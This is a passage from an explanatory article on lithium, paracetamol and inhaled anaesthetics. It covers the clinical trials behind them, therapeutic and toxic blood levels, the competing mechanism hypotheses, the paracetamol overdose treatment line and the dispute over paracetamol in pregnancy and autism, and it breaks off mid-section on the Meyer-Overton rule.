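Schou then studied whether lithium also prevents future episodes. In 1967 he and Poul Christian Baastrup published results for 88 patients followed for up to six and a half years. Episodes became 87 percent less frequent after the patients started lithium. Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd, two London psychiatrists, attacked the study in the *Lancet*. It had no placebo group, and the doctors judging relapses knew who was taking lithium. The patients had also entered the study because they had recently had many episodes, and people selected at their worst tend to improve regardless of treatment. In *The Lithium Controversy*, Blackwell adds that he and Shepherd applied Schou's calculation to 13 patients taking imipramine, an antidepressant, and got similar results.

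Schou's brother had stopped having yearly depressions after starting lithium, and Schou hesitated to put such patients on a placebo. In a trial published in 1970, he, Baastrup and colleagues randomly assigned patients who had been on lithium for at least a year either to continue or to switch to a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them were told who had switched. To limit the risk, the researchers put anyone who relapsed straight back on lithium and stopped the trial as soon as the difference was statistically clear, which took less than six months. Of the bipolar patients, 12 of 22 relapsed on placebo and none of 28 on lithium. Of those who had only depressions, 9 of 17 relapsed on placebo and none of 17 on lithium.

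None of the 45 patients on lithium relapsed, which by the 3/n rule puts the true relapse rate on lithium below about 7 percent over that period, compared with more than half on placebo. Stopping lithium suddenly might bring on relapses, which would exaggerate the difference. Schou and Baastrup answered that if withdrawal were the cause, relapses should have been more common in the first month after the switch to placebo than in each of the next four, and they were not.

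A more important limit is that everyone in the trial had already stayed on lithium for a year or more, so it provides little evidence about people starting the drug. Later trials had more modest results. Blackwell cites a large American trial from 1984 in which only a quarter to a third of patients did well over two years, even on the drugs that worked. In that trial, imipramine also worked better than lithium for people who had only depressions. In the BALANCE trial, which Belmaker discusses, 41 percent of patients on lithium stayed free of episodes, compared with 31 percent on valproate, an epilepsy drug. But lithium prevents episodes in many people with bipolar disorder, and Blackwell now says that Schou was right.

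### The therapeutic window

In *What is the optimal serum level for lithium in the maintenance treatment*, Nolen, Licht and colleagues (2019) put lithium's toxic blood level at about twice its effective level. They surveyed an international group of specialists to reach a consensus on target levels for long-term treatment. Laboratories normally measure the level 12 hours after the last dose because it rises and falls between doses.

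| Blood level (mmol/L) | Use or risk |
|---|---|
| 0.40–0.60 | For adults who respond well but tolerate lithium poorly; usual range for older people |
| 0.60–0.80 | Standard for adults |
| 0.80–1.00 | For adults who respond too little but tolerate it well |
| 1.5 and above | Toxic, according to the US label |

The specialists reached formal agreement only on the levels for adults; a majority supported the lower range for older people. Recommended levels are slightly higher in the United States. Camber Pharmaceuticals' *Lithium Carbonate Capsules Insert* (2020) recommends 0.8 to 1.0 for long-term treatment, and the label published by the FDA gives a general therapeutic range of 0.8 to 1.2. That label warns that some unusually sensitive patients show signs of poisoning within the range. Lithium can take up to 24 hours to spread into the brain, so someone who has taken too much may seem well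 at first.

The evidence for these numbers is weaker than their two decimal places suggest. Nolen and colleagues examined 16 trials and found that none met their original criteria, so they loosened the criteria and kept seven. Four of those suggested that levels above roughly 0.45 to 0.60 work better. Ordinary medical records can't settle the question, because doctors raise the dose in patients who are doing badly, which links high levels to poor results. Hsu, in *Lithium concentration and recurrence risk during maintenance*, pooled trials covering 940 patients and estimated that a level of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a new episode by 0.42, and a level of 0.8 by 0.27. If half of untreated patients would relapse, about 30 percent would do so at 0.4 and 21 percent at 0.8. Most of the benefit therefore comes by 0.4, well below the toxic range, and raising the level to 0.8 adds a smaller benefit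 at greater risk.

### How the kidneys set the level

The body does not break lithium down. Almost all of it leaves through the kidneys, which filter it out of the blood and then take most of it back, much as they do with sodium. Clearance is the volume of blood fluid that the kidneys completely free of lithium in a given time. Once a patient has taken the same dose for a week or so, the amount leaving each day equals the amount coming in, and

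average level = daily dose / daily clearance

MedEx's *lithium carbonate prescribing information* gives a starting dose of 300 mg three times a day. The daily total of 900 mg contains about 24.4 mmol of lithium, almost exactly the amount Schou's team recommended in 1954. In a patient whose lithium clearance is 32 litres a day, the average blood level is 24.4 / 32, or about 0.76 mmol/L, near the top of the standard range.

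Suppose the patient then starts a blood pressure tablet that cuts clearance by a quarter, to 24 litres a day. Some diuretics can do this, and painkillers such as ibuprofen also slow lithium removal. The level rises to about 1.0 on the same lithium dose. If clearance falls to half of normal, perhaps because of dehydration and kidney trouble together, the level reaches 1.5 and the patient is in danger. Cade's dose of 600 mg of the carbonate three times a day would bring the level to 1.5 even with normal clearance.

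By the same formula, if clearance falls by a quarter, cutting the dose by a quarter returns the blood level to what it was. Camber Pharmaceuticals advises lower starting doses and frequent tests for patients with mild to moderate kidney impairment, and advises against lithium for those with severe impairment. MedEx reproduces a warning that doctors should have access to prompt, accurate blood tests before starting anyone on lithium. A laboratory can measure the lithium level in a blood sample, whereas doctors giving electroconvulsive therapy have to find each patient's seizure threshold by trial.

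Doctors can adjust the dose of lithium without knowing how it acts on the brain, as they can with modafinil in liver disease. Kidney physiology explains how a stomach upset, a new prescription or a hot week can make a safe dose dangerous, so a doctor can predict the effect even in a patient who has never faced that situation. Researchers have no comparable explanation of how lithium helps patients.

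### Inositol, GSK-3 and other candidate mechanisms

The inositol depletion hypothesis dominated research for about two decades. Many signals that reach a nerve cell make it split a fatty molecule in its membrane. One fragment releases calcium inside the cell and changes the cell's activity. The cell then breaks this fragment down to inositol, a sugar-like substance, and uses it to rebuild the membrane molecule. Lithium blocks inositol monophosphatase, an enzyme near the end of this recycling, at about 0.8 mmol/L, a level that patients reach. It binds to the enzyme only while the enzyme is working, so it should affect overactive cells most and leave quiet ones largely unaffected. That would explain why a drug for mania does not simply sedate.

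Other evidence also fits the hypothesis. *Inositol Phosphates and Synthesizing Enzymes* (2025) notes that valproate and carbamazepine, two chemically unrelated drugs for bipolar disorder, also lower inositol. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reports that mice without either of two genes involved in handling inositol behave like mice on lithium. But ebselen, which blocks the same enzyme as lithium and lowers inositol in the brain, failed to reproduce lithium's effects in important behavioural tests. That result came in 2020 from Belmaker's laboratory, which had produced much of the evidence for the hypothesis. It does not disprove the hypothesis, because mouse behaviour is a crude stand-in for bipolar disorder, but most of the supporting evidence came from the same kind of experiment.

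The main rival explanation is that lithium works by inhibiting glycogen synthase kinase-3 (GSK-3), an enzyme that changes the activity of more than a hundred other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. Two teams showed in 1996 that lithium inhibits GSK-3 directly. Lithium also inhibits it indirectly by promoting a chemical change that switches the enzyme off, and researchers have found that change in blood cells from bipolar patients after lithium treatment. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* (2026) counts GSK-3 inhibition among lithium's key mechanisms, and *Molecular interplay between glycogen synthase kinase 3 beta and A-kinase anchoring protein* (2026) calls one form of the enzyme lithium's major target.

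Belmaker puts the concentration needed to inhibit GSK-3 directly at about 2.1 mmol/L, roughly three times the standard blood level and well into the toxic range, so the effect may have more to do with poisoning than with treatment. Lithium's indirect inhibition of the enzyme might make up for this. A genetic study of 40,000 people with bipolar disorder found no common variant of the gene for the main form of GSK-3 that raised the risk of the illness. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a drug can work on an enzyme that has nothing to do with the cause of a disease. A selective GSK-3 inhibitor that reached the brain would be a better test, but after more than twenty years nobody has developed one suitable for trials as a replacement for lithium.

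In laboratory experiments, lithium also raises production of brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), a protein that helps nerve cells survive. Blood levels of BDNF fall during episodes of mania and depression and rise after successful treatment. Sakrajda and Rybakowski describe patients who had done extremely well on lithium and had normal BDNF levels after 20 or more years of illness. Since BDNF also rises after successful treatment with other drugs, the rise may be a sign of recovery rather than its cause.

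The circadian hypothesis starts from the disturbed sleep and daily rhythms of bipolar disorder. GSK-3 modifies proteins in the body's internal clock, so lithium could steady mood by steadying the clock. This explanation also requires lithium to inhibit GSK-3 enough at ordinary doses, so it has the same difficulty with concentration. Better sleep after treatment is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because people also sleep better when mania ends for other reasons.

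Sakrajda and Rybakowski think the findings are converging, since many newer ones lead back to GSK-3 or inositol. Belmaker is more sceptical and points out that in every decade, researchers found that lithium affected whatever part of the cell was then in fashion. Most psychiatric drugs act on particular receptors at nanomolar concentrations. Lithium's concentration is about a million times higher, and a simple ion at that level is likely to disturb many processes at once. GSK-3 also has a hundred targets, so it will turn up in many studies whether or not it matters for mood. Belmaker's doubts seem justified, because researchers have identified many of lithium's effects on cells but not which ones keep patients well.

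### Predicting who will respond

No laboratory test can predict whether lithium will work for a patient. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* (2026) reports that there is still no biological marker specific to lithium's effects. An international study of 2,563 patients found a single region of the genome associated with response, but Belmaker thinks this region is unlikely to explain much of the difference in response between patients.

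The best clues to who will respond to lithium are clinical. Schou argued that it works best in people who recover fully between episodes and have relatives with bipolar disorder, while some other drugs do better in less typical cases. Belmaker objects that people who recover fully between episodes may do well on almost any treatment, and that nobody has properly tested whether lithium works better for them than the alternatives. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* (2026) cites evidence from routine practice that lithium compares very well with other mood stabilisers. That evidence is hard to interpret, because doctors tend to choose lithium for patients with healthy kidneys who will turn up for blood tests.

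The doctor and patient have to try lithium to find out whether it works. If it is going to help with mania, it usually does so within weeks, but its effect on preventing new episodes takes far longer to judge. If episodes came at random, someone who had one every eight months on average would have about a 37 percent chance of going eight months without one even if lithium did nothing. The chance of going two years without one would be about 5 percent, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

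### Kidney and thyroid damage

Lithium can harm a patient even if the blood level stays in the right range for decades. It interferes with the thyroid, most often leaving it underactive, which causes tiredness and weight gain and can look like depression. Long-term use can also reduce kidney function, and Belmaker reports growing concern about the parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood. *Optimal range of lithium serum levels for safer use in bipolar disorder* (Chan, 2025) describes research in Hong Kong that identified lithium levels associated with thyroid disease and with moderate or worse chronic kidney disease. These risks are another reason to use the lowest level that works.

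Doctors test kidney and thyroid function before treatment and every few months during it. When the kidneys filter less, creatinine, a waste product of muscle, builds up in the blood. When the thyroid is underactive, the pituitary gland releases more of the hormone that stimulates it. Both changes can appear before the patient feels ill. A rising lithium level can also be a sign of declining kidney function. If clearance falls from 32 to 24 litres a day over several years, the level rises from 0.76 to 1.0 on an unchanged dose.

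An underactive thyroid is easy to treat with hormone tablets, and the patient can usually stay on lithium. Kidney damage is harder to treat, because lost function may not return. The doctor can lower the dose and watch the results, or switch to another drug, but nobody can predict whether the new drug will work for a patient whom lithium has kept well for twenty years.

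## Paracetamol: disputed pain relief and well-understood liver damage

Paracetamol, called acetaminophen in North America, is sold under brand names including Tylenol and Panadol. Adults take up to 1 g at a time and at most 4 g a day for pain or fever. An overdose of around 10 g can destroy the liver. Paracetamol's therapeutic window is somewhat wider than lithium's, but people buy it in supermarkets and take it without blood monitoring.

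Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Paracetamol*, date the drug's first synthesis to 1878. Early tests wrongly suggested that it harmed the blood, so for decades doctors used two related drugs instead, acetanilide and phenacetin. In the late 1940s Bernard Brodie and colleagues showed that the body turns both into paracetamol, which accounts for much of their effect. Paracetamol went on sale in the United States in 1950 and in Europe over the following years, and it replaced phenacetin as doctors learned that long-term use of phenacetin damaged the kidneys.

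Nicolas and colleagues point out that paracetamol gained its good reputation by comparison with other painkillers. It was safer than phenacetin, and it did not cause stomach bleeding like aspirin or addiction like opioids. Much of that reputation formed before large randomised trials were common.

### Prostaglandins, COX-3 and serotonin

Injured tissue makes prostaglandins, substances that cause swelling and make nerve endings more sensitive to pain. In the brain, they also raise body temperature. Enzymes called cyclooxygenases (COX) produce them. COX-1 mostly supports routine functions, such as protecting the stomach lining, while COX-2 becomes active in inflamed tissue. Aspirin and ibuprofen relieve pain by blocking these enzymes, and pharmacologists long assumed that paracetamol did the same. In 1972 Rod Flower and John Vane found that paracetamol reduced prostaglandin production more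 strongly in tissue from dogs' brains than from their spleens. An effect mainly in the brain would explain why paracetamol lowers a fever but does little for a swollen joint.

Paracetamol blocks COX-2 in people. *Old and New Analgesic Acetaminophen* (2025) describes a study in which COX-2 activity in volunteers' blood fell by more than 80 percent after they took 1 g. Blocking COX-1 to the same degree took about four times the concentration. Paracetamol may reduce swelling so little because inflamed tissue contains a lot of peroxide, which counteracts the drug's effect on the enzymes.

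It is uncertain whether paracetamol relieves pain by inhibiting COX. In mice, a dose of paracetamol that reduced pain behaviour did not change the amount of prostaglandin in the brain, while ibuprofen cut it by more than 90 percent. Paracetamol also worked in the early phase of a standard pain test, where ibuprofen had no effect. But the mice received 200 mg per kilogram, while an adult taking 1 g receives about 14 mg per kilogram. In one study, people having wisdom teeth removed had less prostaglandin at the wound after taking paracetamol, so COX inhibition may well contribute to pain relief in people. It is the accepted explanation for how paracetamol reduces fever, according to *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management*.

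In 2002 another team found a variant of COX-1 in the dog brain that seemed to explain how paracetamol works, because the drug blocked it more easily than COX-1 or COX-2. They named it COX-3. The comparison was flawed, because the team tested dog COX-3 against mouse COX-1 and COX-2 in insect cells, and the cells with COX-3 made 5 to 25 times less prostaglandin even without paracetamol. Paracetamol blocks COX more easily when cells are making little prostaglandin, so the apparent difference was probably an artefact. Later genetic work found that humans have no full-length, working version of COX-3, and most researchers dropped it as an explanation.

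Another possible explanation is that paracetamol works through serotonin. Nerve fibres that run from the brainstem to the spinal cord release this signalling chemical and can dampen incoming pain signals. Blocking this pathway weakens paracetamol's effect in rodents. In human volunteers, Gisèle Pickering and colleagues found that tropisetron and granisetron, two anti-nausea drugs that block the serotonin receptor 5-HT3, cancelled the pain relief. But when other researchers reduced the number of 5-HT3 receptors in rodents, paracetamol still worked, and tropisetron could still stop it. Tropisetron must therefore also act on something else, which nobody has identified. A trial in surgical patients also found that ondansetron, another 5-HT3 blocker, did not weaken paracetamol's effect. Serotonin probably accounts for part of the pain relief, but this does not explain how paracetamol activates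 the pathway.

### AM404 in the brain and in the nerves

Since 2005, the leading candidate for the source of paracetamol's pain relief has been AM404, a substance the body makes from the drug. The liver removes part of the paracetamol molecule, leaving p-aminophenol, which passes into the brain, where the enzyme FAAH joins it to a fatty acid to form AM404. AM404 activates TRPV1, a channel better known for its response to chilli peppers. Activating TRPV1 in the skin causes pain, but activating it in some parts of the brain suppresses pain, apparently through cannabinoid receptors and serotonin fibres.

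The animal evidence is good. *An Updated Review on the Metabolite (AM404)-Mediated Central Mechanism of Action* (Mallet, Desmeules and colleagues, 2023) lists experiments in which paracetamol stopped relieving pain after researchers blocked FAAH or removed TRPV1 or the cannabinoid receptor CB1. Injecting AM404 into the brain relieved pain directly. The main finding in people is that 17 of 26 patients who had taken 1 g of paracetamol had AM404 in their spinal fluid. This shows that the human body makes AM404 but doesn't establish that AM404 relieves pain in people. One of the review's four authors works for UPSA, a company that sells paracetamol.

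Very little AM404 is found in the brain after a dose of paracetamol. *AM404, paracetamol metabolite, prevents prostaglandin synthesis in activated microglia* gives the original measurement of 0.14 picomoles per gram of brain, 20 minutes after an injection of 30 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, a dose comparable to 2 g in an adult. Each gram of brain therefore held less than one molecule of AM404 for every million molecules of paracetamol injected per gram of body weight. AM404 is potent, so this might be enough to relieve pain. It also blocks COX in the brain's immune cells, so the AM404 and prostaglandin explanations may overlap.

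In June 2025, Maatuf, Kushnir and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported evidence that paracetamol acts outside the brain (*The analgesic paracetamol metabolite AM404 acts peripherally to directly inhibit sodium channels*). They found that the nerve cells that detect injury make AM404 from paracetamol. A nerve cell fires when sodium rushes in through channels in its membrane. AM404 blocked two of these channels, NaV1.7 and NaV1.8, at the same spot where local anaesthetics bind, and the cells stopped firing. Other products of paracetamol had no such effect. Rats given AM404 showed less pain behaviour, whether or not they had an inflamed paw or other injury.

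The experiments used rats and cells, and they do not establish that a person who swallows 1 g of paracetamol gets enough AM404 in the nerve endings to block the channels, so Hebrew University's press release *Why Paracetamol Works* (2025) goes too far in announcing the end of a "longstanding mystery". The target itself is plausible, since US regulators approved suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 blocker, for acute pain in people in early 2025. But in one earlier animal study, paracetamol lost its effect after researchers injected a FAAH blocker into the brain, and kept it when they gave the blocker elsewhere in the body. The opposite result would be expected if paracetamol acted mainly at the nerve endings.

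Another proposed explanation does not involve AM404. Ray, Salzer and colleagues (2019), in *The paracetamol metabolite N-acetylp-benzoquinone imine reduces excitability*, found that NAPQI, the breakdown product that poisons the liver, makes pain-carrying nerve cells less excitable by opening a potassium channel called Kv7. Stampf, Ciotu and colleagues (2022), in *Analgesic Action of Acetaminophen via Kv7 Channels*, weakened paracetamol's effect in live animals with inflammation by giving them a drug that blocks these channels. The blocker had no effect when injected around the spinal cord, which again suggests that paracetamol acts outside the brain and spinal cord.

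A direct test would be to give volunteers paracetamol together with a drug that blocks FAAH. If AM404 is responsible, whether it acts in the brain or in the nerves, most of the pain relief should disappear. Repeating the test with a blocker that cannot enter the brain would then show where AM404 acts.

### Which kinds of pain it relieves

In trials, paracetamol works much better for some kinds of pain than others, and it does best after surgery. In a Cochrane review of single doses for postoperative pain, about half the patients on paracetamol got at least 50 percent relief over four to six hours, compared with about a fifth on placebo. The benefit was far smaller for tension headaches. In another Cochrane review, 24 percent of people with these headaches were free of pain two hours after taking 1 g, compared with 19 percent on placebo.

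Doctors also recommended it for decades as the first drug to try for back pain, largely by extrapolating from other kinds of acute pain. In 2014 Christopher Williams and colleagues published the first large trial, run in Sydney with about 1,650 people who had recently developed low back pain. One group took paracetamol regularly, another took it as needed, and the third took a placebo. Half the patients in each paracetamol group had recovered after 17 days, compared with 16 days in the placebo group. Paracetamol did not improve pain, disability or sleep either. Most patients recovered quickly whatever they took, so their doctors could easily have thought the drug was working.

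Pooled trials showed the same result for back pain, where paracetamol differed from placebo by about half a point on a 100-point scale. In osteoarthritis the benefit was about four points, which is statistically significant but probably too small for most patients to notice. British guidelines no longer recommend paracetamol alone for low back pain, and American guidelines now recommend it only conditionally for osteoarthritis. Nicolas and colleagues report that prescribing has changed much less.

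Some researchers argue that paracetamol acts mainly in the brain, which would explain the trial results because the drug would have little effect on inflamed joints. But they made this argument after the trials, and nobody had used any of the candidate mechanisms to predict that paracetamol would help after a tooth extraction but not for back pain.

### How researchers explained the liver damage

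In 1966 two Edinburgh doctors, Davidson and Eastham, described two people who had died of liver failure after taking large overdoses of paracetamol. Doctors had first tried the drug more than 70 years earlier, and it had been on sale for 10 years in Britain and 16 in the United States. The danger was easy to miss because ordinary doses do not harm the liver and few people took overdoses before the drug became popular. Those who did often had only nausea on the first day, and their livers failed two to four days later.

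The explanation came within a decade, mostly from a group at the US National Institutes of Health that included Brodie. The liver attaches sulphate or a sugar acid to most of a normal dose, which the kidneys then excrete. P450 enzymes turn a small share, usually 5 to 10 percent, into a highly reactive product that chemists later identified as NAPQI. Glutathione, a small molecule stored in liver cells, binds NAPQI and makes it harmless.

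An overdose uses up the available sulphate, so P450 enzymes process more of the paracetamol. The cells then use glutathione faster than they can replace it. Once glutathione falls below about 30 percent of its normal level, NAPQI binds to the cells' own proteins, including those in the mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy. The mitochondria fail and the cells die.

The group tested each link in mice. The same dose of paracetamol killed more liver cells when they stimulated the P450 enzymes with another drug, and fewer when they blocked the enzymes. Using up the glutathione beforehand made the damage worse. Giving the mice cysteine, which cells use to make glutathione, protected them.

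The explanation for the liver damage also applies to patients who have never been in a trial. Mallet and colleagues note that malnutrition and alcoholism can lower a person's glutathione or raise the activity of the P450 enzymes, so even a usual dose may be dangerous. Doctors can therefore use this explanation to advise a lower dose limit for these patients.

### Acetylcysteine and the treatment line

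If a lack of glutathione kills liver cells, replacing it should protect them. Glutathione hardly enters liver cells, so doctors looked for a substance that the cells could convert into it. Laurie Prescott's group in Edinburgh had success with cysteamine in 1974, but it made patients very sick. The group then turned to acetylcysteine, which lung doctors already used to loosen mucus and which the body converts to cysteine.

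In 1979 Prescott and colleagues reported on 100 patients with severe poisoning who had received acetylcysteine through a drip. Severe liver damage developed in one of the 62 patients treated within ten hours of the overdose and in 20 of the 38 treated later. It had developed in 33 of 57 earlier patients who received only supportive care. The patients were not randomised, but a fall from 58 percent to under 2 percent is too large for differences between the groups to explain. The loss of benefit after about eight hours also fits the mechanism, since a large overdose takes roughly that long to exhaust the glutathione.

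Acetylcysteine helps some patients even after their livers have failed. In a randomised trial of 50 such patients, published in 1991, 48 percent survived with it and 20 percent without it. Most of the NAPQI has formed by that stage, so restoring glutathione cannot fully explain the benefit. Doctors give the antidote this late mainly because of the trial's result.

A doctor still has to decide whom to treat, because patients often don't know how much they took. The mechanism did not supply the numbers for that. Prescott had measured paracetamol in the blood of overdose patients before an antidote existed and recorded who developed liver damage. In 1975 Barry Rumack and Henry Matthew used such data to draw a line on a chart of blood level against time since the overdose. Patients above it had a high risk and those below it a low one. Their line started at 200 micrograms per millilitre at four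 hours and halved every four hours. American regulators asked for a safety margin of 25 percent, so the US treatment line starts at 150:

treatment level = 150 × 2^(−(t − 4)/4)

where t is the number of hours since the overdose. Britain lowered its line further in 2012, to start at 100.

| Hours since overdose | Original line (µg/mL) | US line (µg/mL) | UK line (µg/mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
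| 8 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 12 | 50 | 38 | 25 |
| 16 | 25 | 19 | 13 |

If a patient has a blood level of 90 and reports taking the overdose four hours ago, the level is well below the US line. If the overdose was actually eight hours ago, the same level is above the line and the patient needs the antidote at once. The chart therefore works only for a single overdose at a known time. It can't be used before four hours, because the gut may still be absorbing the drug. It also doesn't apply to someone who has taken too much for several days, because the blood level may be low while the liver is dying. Slow-release tablets, and opioids that slow the gut, can put a patient above the line after a first test below it.

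It is hard to say how large the margin should be. The 2012 change cost about £17 million for each life saved, according to one British analysis, because hospitals had to treat many more people at low risk. Acetylcysteine also causes allergy-like reactions in some of them.

### Pack sizes and tablet strengths

Many people who take an overdose do so on impulse, with whatever is in the house. In September 1998 Britain limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Keith Hawton and colleagues compared the years before and after in England and Wales, and estimated that there were 765 fewer deaths by suicide or of undetermined intent from paracetamol alone in the eleven years after the change, a fall of 43 percent. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61 percent, though the number of transplants did not clearly change.

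Other researchers objected that deaths from poisoning with several other drugs were also falling in those years. Hawton's team adjusted for that trend, and their estimate changed very little. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause, but the limit probably saved hundreds of lives.

The United States has no such limit on packs. Its regulators instead acted on accidental overdoses, which often happen when someone takes a prescription painkiller without realising that it contains paracetamol as well as an opioid. In 2011 the FDA gave manufacturers three years to cut the paracetamol in these products to 325 mg per tablet. Babak Orandi and colleagues found that hospital admissions for poisoning with these combinations fell from 12.2 per 100,000 admissions just before the announcement to 4.4 by the end of 2019. Doctors were also prescribing fewer opioids by then, which must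 account for some of the fall, and the figures do not show how many deaths the rule prevented.

### The dispute over pregnancy and autism

On 22 September 2025 President Trump and the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., linked paracetamol in pregnancy to autism. The same day the FDA began the process of changing the drug's label to mention a possible association with autism and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The agency also said that "a causal relationship has not been established". Kenvue, which makes Tylenol, objected in a 42-page response, as Axios' *Tylenol maker fights safety label change* (2025) reported.

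No one has established how ordinary doses would cause autism, so researchers can't rely on a known mechanism as they can for liver damage. A large randomised trial would be hard to justify, because high fever can harm the fetus and the usual alternatives, aspirin and ibuprofen, have known risks in pregnancy. Researchers therefore have to compare diagnoses in children whose mothers took paracetamol during pregnancy with those in children whose mothers did not.

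A review by Diddier Prada and colleagues in August 2025, which HealthDay summarised, found a positive association in 27 of 46 studies of this kind. But in Danish records, women who took paracetamol while pregnant were older, heavier and more often ill than those who didn't. Some of the genes that contribute to autism or ADHD may also make a mother more prone to pain, and she would pass them on whether or not she took paracetamol.

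Researchers can remove much of this by comparing siblings whose mother took paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another. The children have the same mother, usually have the same father and home, and share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If paracetamol causes autism, the exposed child should still have a higher risk than the unexposed sibling.

The largest such study, *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism*, appeared in JAMA in 2024 and covered nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden. By age ten, 1.53 percent of exposed children and 1.33 percent of unexposed children had an autism diagnosis. After adjustment for recorded differences between the mothers, the rate of diagnosis was 5 percent higher in exposed children (hazard ratio 1.05). The association disappeared when siblings were compared, with a hazard ratio of 0.98 (95 percent confidence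 interval 0.93 to 1.04).

Studies published in 2026 mostly agree. MIMS's *Prenatal paracetamol exposure cleared of ASD, ADHD risk in offspring* reports a hazard ratio for autism of 1.00 (0.91 to 1.11) among siblings in Hong Kong. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* gives a Danish figure of 1.09 (0.91 to 1.27), which is too imprecise to exclude a modest increase. An 11 percent increase, the upper limit of the Hong Kong interval, would mean about 15 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children at the Swedish rate.

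The sibling method has its own weaknesses. The Danish study counted only prescriptions, and most women buy paracetamol without one, so many children counted as unexposed had been exposed. Such errors pull the result towards no difference, especially in sibling comparisons. Epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports that a study of two million births in Taiwan found no association among siblings overall. But the hazard ratio for autism was 1.75 when only the older child was exposed and 0.74 when only the younger was. A drug can hardly cause autism in older siblings and prevent it in younger ones, so something tied to birth order must be distorting the figures, perhaps because parents behave differently in pregnancy after an older child's diagnosis. The overall hazard ratio near 1 could therefore come partly from two errors cancelling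 out.

The reviews disagree largely over what makes a study good. Prada's team found positive associations more often in the studies it rated higher. A review in the BMJ gave little weight to the earlier reviews because only one of nine included studies with sibling comparisons. *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues, January 2026) pooled 17 studies and found no association with autism, ADHD or intellectual disability. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) describes a further review in October, which found that the apparent risks shrank in the best studies, although small ones remained in some analyses. The sibling studies deserve more weight because inherited risk is the most obvious rival explanation and the other designs barely address it. They make a large effect very unlikely,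 but they can't exclude a small one, especially from heavy use over many weeks.

In the United States, the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine again recommended paracetamol in June 2026 as the first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy. In July a federal appeals court revived more than 500 lawsuits against Kenvue that link the drug to autism, ruling that a judge had wrongly excluded three of the families' expert witnesses. Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the drug causes autism. The court has since refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*, so the cases go back to the judge who had dismissed them.

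## General anaesthesia: a dose rule without an agreed mechanism

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave Gilbert Abbott ether to breathe at Massachusetts General Hospital, and a surgeon removed a tumour from Abbott's neck. Abbott lay motionless and said afterwards that he had felt no pain. *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia* (McDonough, 2026) describes this as the first public demonstration of ether. More than 300 million people a year now have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*. Patients inhale some anaesthetics, such as sevoflurane, and receive others, such as propofol, through a vein. Researchers still disagree about how these drugs make people unconscious, but anaesthetists have a fairly exact rule for dosing the inhaled ones.

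### The dose that keeps half of patients still

In the 1950s anaesthetists knew that about 1 percent halothane kept a patient still during surgery, but they could not use this figure to work out the dose of any other vapour. Vital Times (2017) describes how Giles Merkel and Ted Eger changed that in 1963. They gave dogs an anaesthetic, clamped the tail or applied an electric current, and looked for the lowest concentration at which the dog did not move. They measured the concentration in the alveoli, the tiny air sacs of the lungs, rather than in the inhaled gas. The alveolar level better indicates how much anaesthetic has reached the brain and spinal cord, and anaesthetists can measure it in the last part of each exhaled breath.

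The minimum alveolar concentration (MAC) is the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts them. For sevoflurane it is about 1.8 percent. For nitrous oxide it is 104 percent, so even the pure gas, with no room left for oxygen, would not keep half of patients still at normal air pressure.

People differ little in the concentration they need. StatPearls gives a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so if the values follow a bell curve, 84 percent of patients will lie still at 1.1 MAC and 98 percent at 1.2 MAC. The seizure threshold in electroconvulsive therapy, by contrast, varies at least twelvefold. Sex and the length of the operation do not affect MAC. Red-haired people need somewhat more anaesthetic, and pregnant women need up to 30 percent less, for unclear reasons. MAC also falls by 4 to 5 percent for each degree the body cools.

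Age has a predictable effect:

MAC at a given age = MAC at 40 × 10^(−0.00269 × (age − 40))

The required concentration falls by about 6 percent per decade of age. An 80-year-old needs 78 percent of the concentration that a 40-year-old needs, or about 1.4 percent sevoflurane.

Doses of different inhaled anaesthetics roughly add up, so half a MAC of nitrous oxide and half a MAC of sevoflurane together act like one MAC of either. Textbook figures reproduced by Skyscape, a publisher of medical reference works, show how closely this rule holds for two anaesthetics. Nitrous oxide at 65 percent is 0.63 MAC, so the remaining 0.37 MAC should require 0.67 percent sevoflurane or 0.44 percent isoflurane. The measured values, in 60 to 70 percent nitrous oxide, are 0.66 and 0.56 percent, so the rule is almost exact for sevoflurane, but its prediction for isoflurane is about a fifth too low.

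MAC measures movement, which inhaled anaesthetics suppress mainly in the spinal cord. In rats, cutting the connections between the brain and spinal cord did not change MAC. Patients stop responding to spoken commands at about a third of MAC and stop forming memories at about a quarter, so a patient given enough gas to lie still is normally well above both concentrations. Other drugs can make stillness a less reliable sign of unconsciousness. Opioids lower MAC but may not lower the concentration needed for unconsciousness by as much. Muscle relaxants prevent movement at any concentration of gas, so a paralysed patient who is getting too little gas could lie still while awake.

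### The Meyer-Overton rule and its exceptions

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the more potent it is as an anaesthetic. The oil-gas partition coefficient measures this solubility. It is the concentration of the substance in oil divided by its concentration in the gas above the oil, once the two have settled into balance. In modern terms the rule is

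MAC × oil-gas partition coefficient ≈ constant

with MAC in atmospheres, so that 1 percent is 0.01. Eger, Ionescu and colleagues (1999), in *Minimum alveolar anesthetic concentration of fluorinated alkanols in rats*, put the constant at 1.82 atmospheres, with a standard deviation of 0.56. Textbook values for six common anaesthetics, most of them from Skyscape, give these products:

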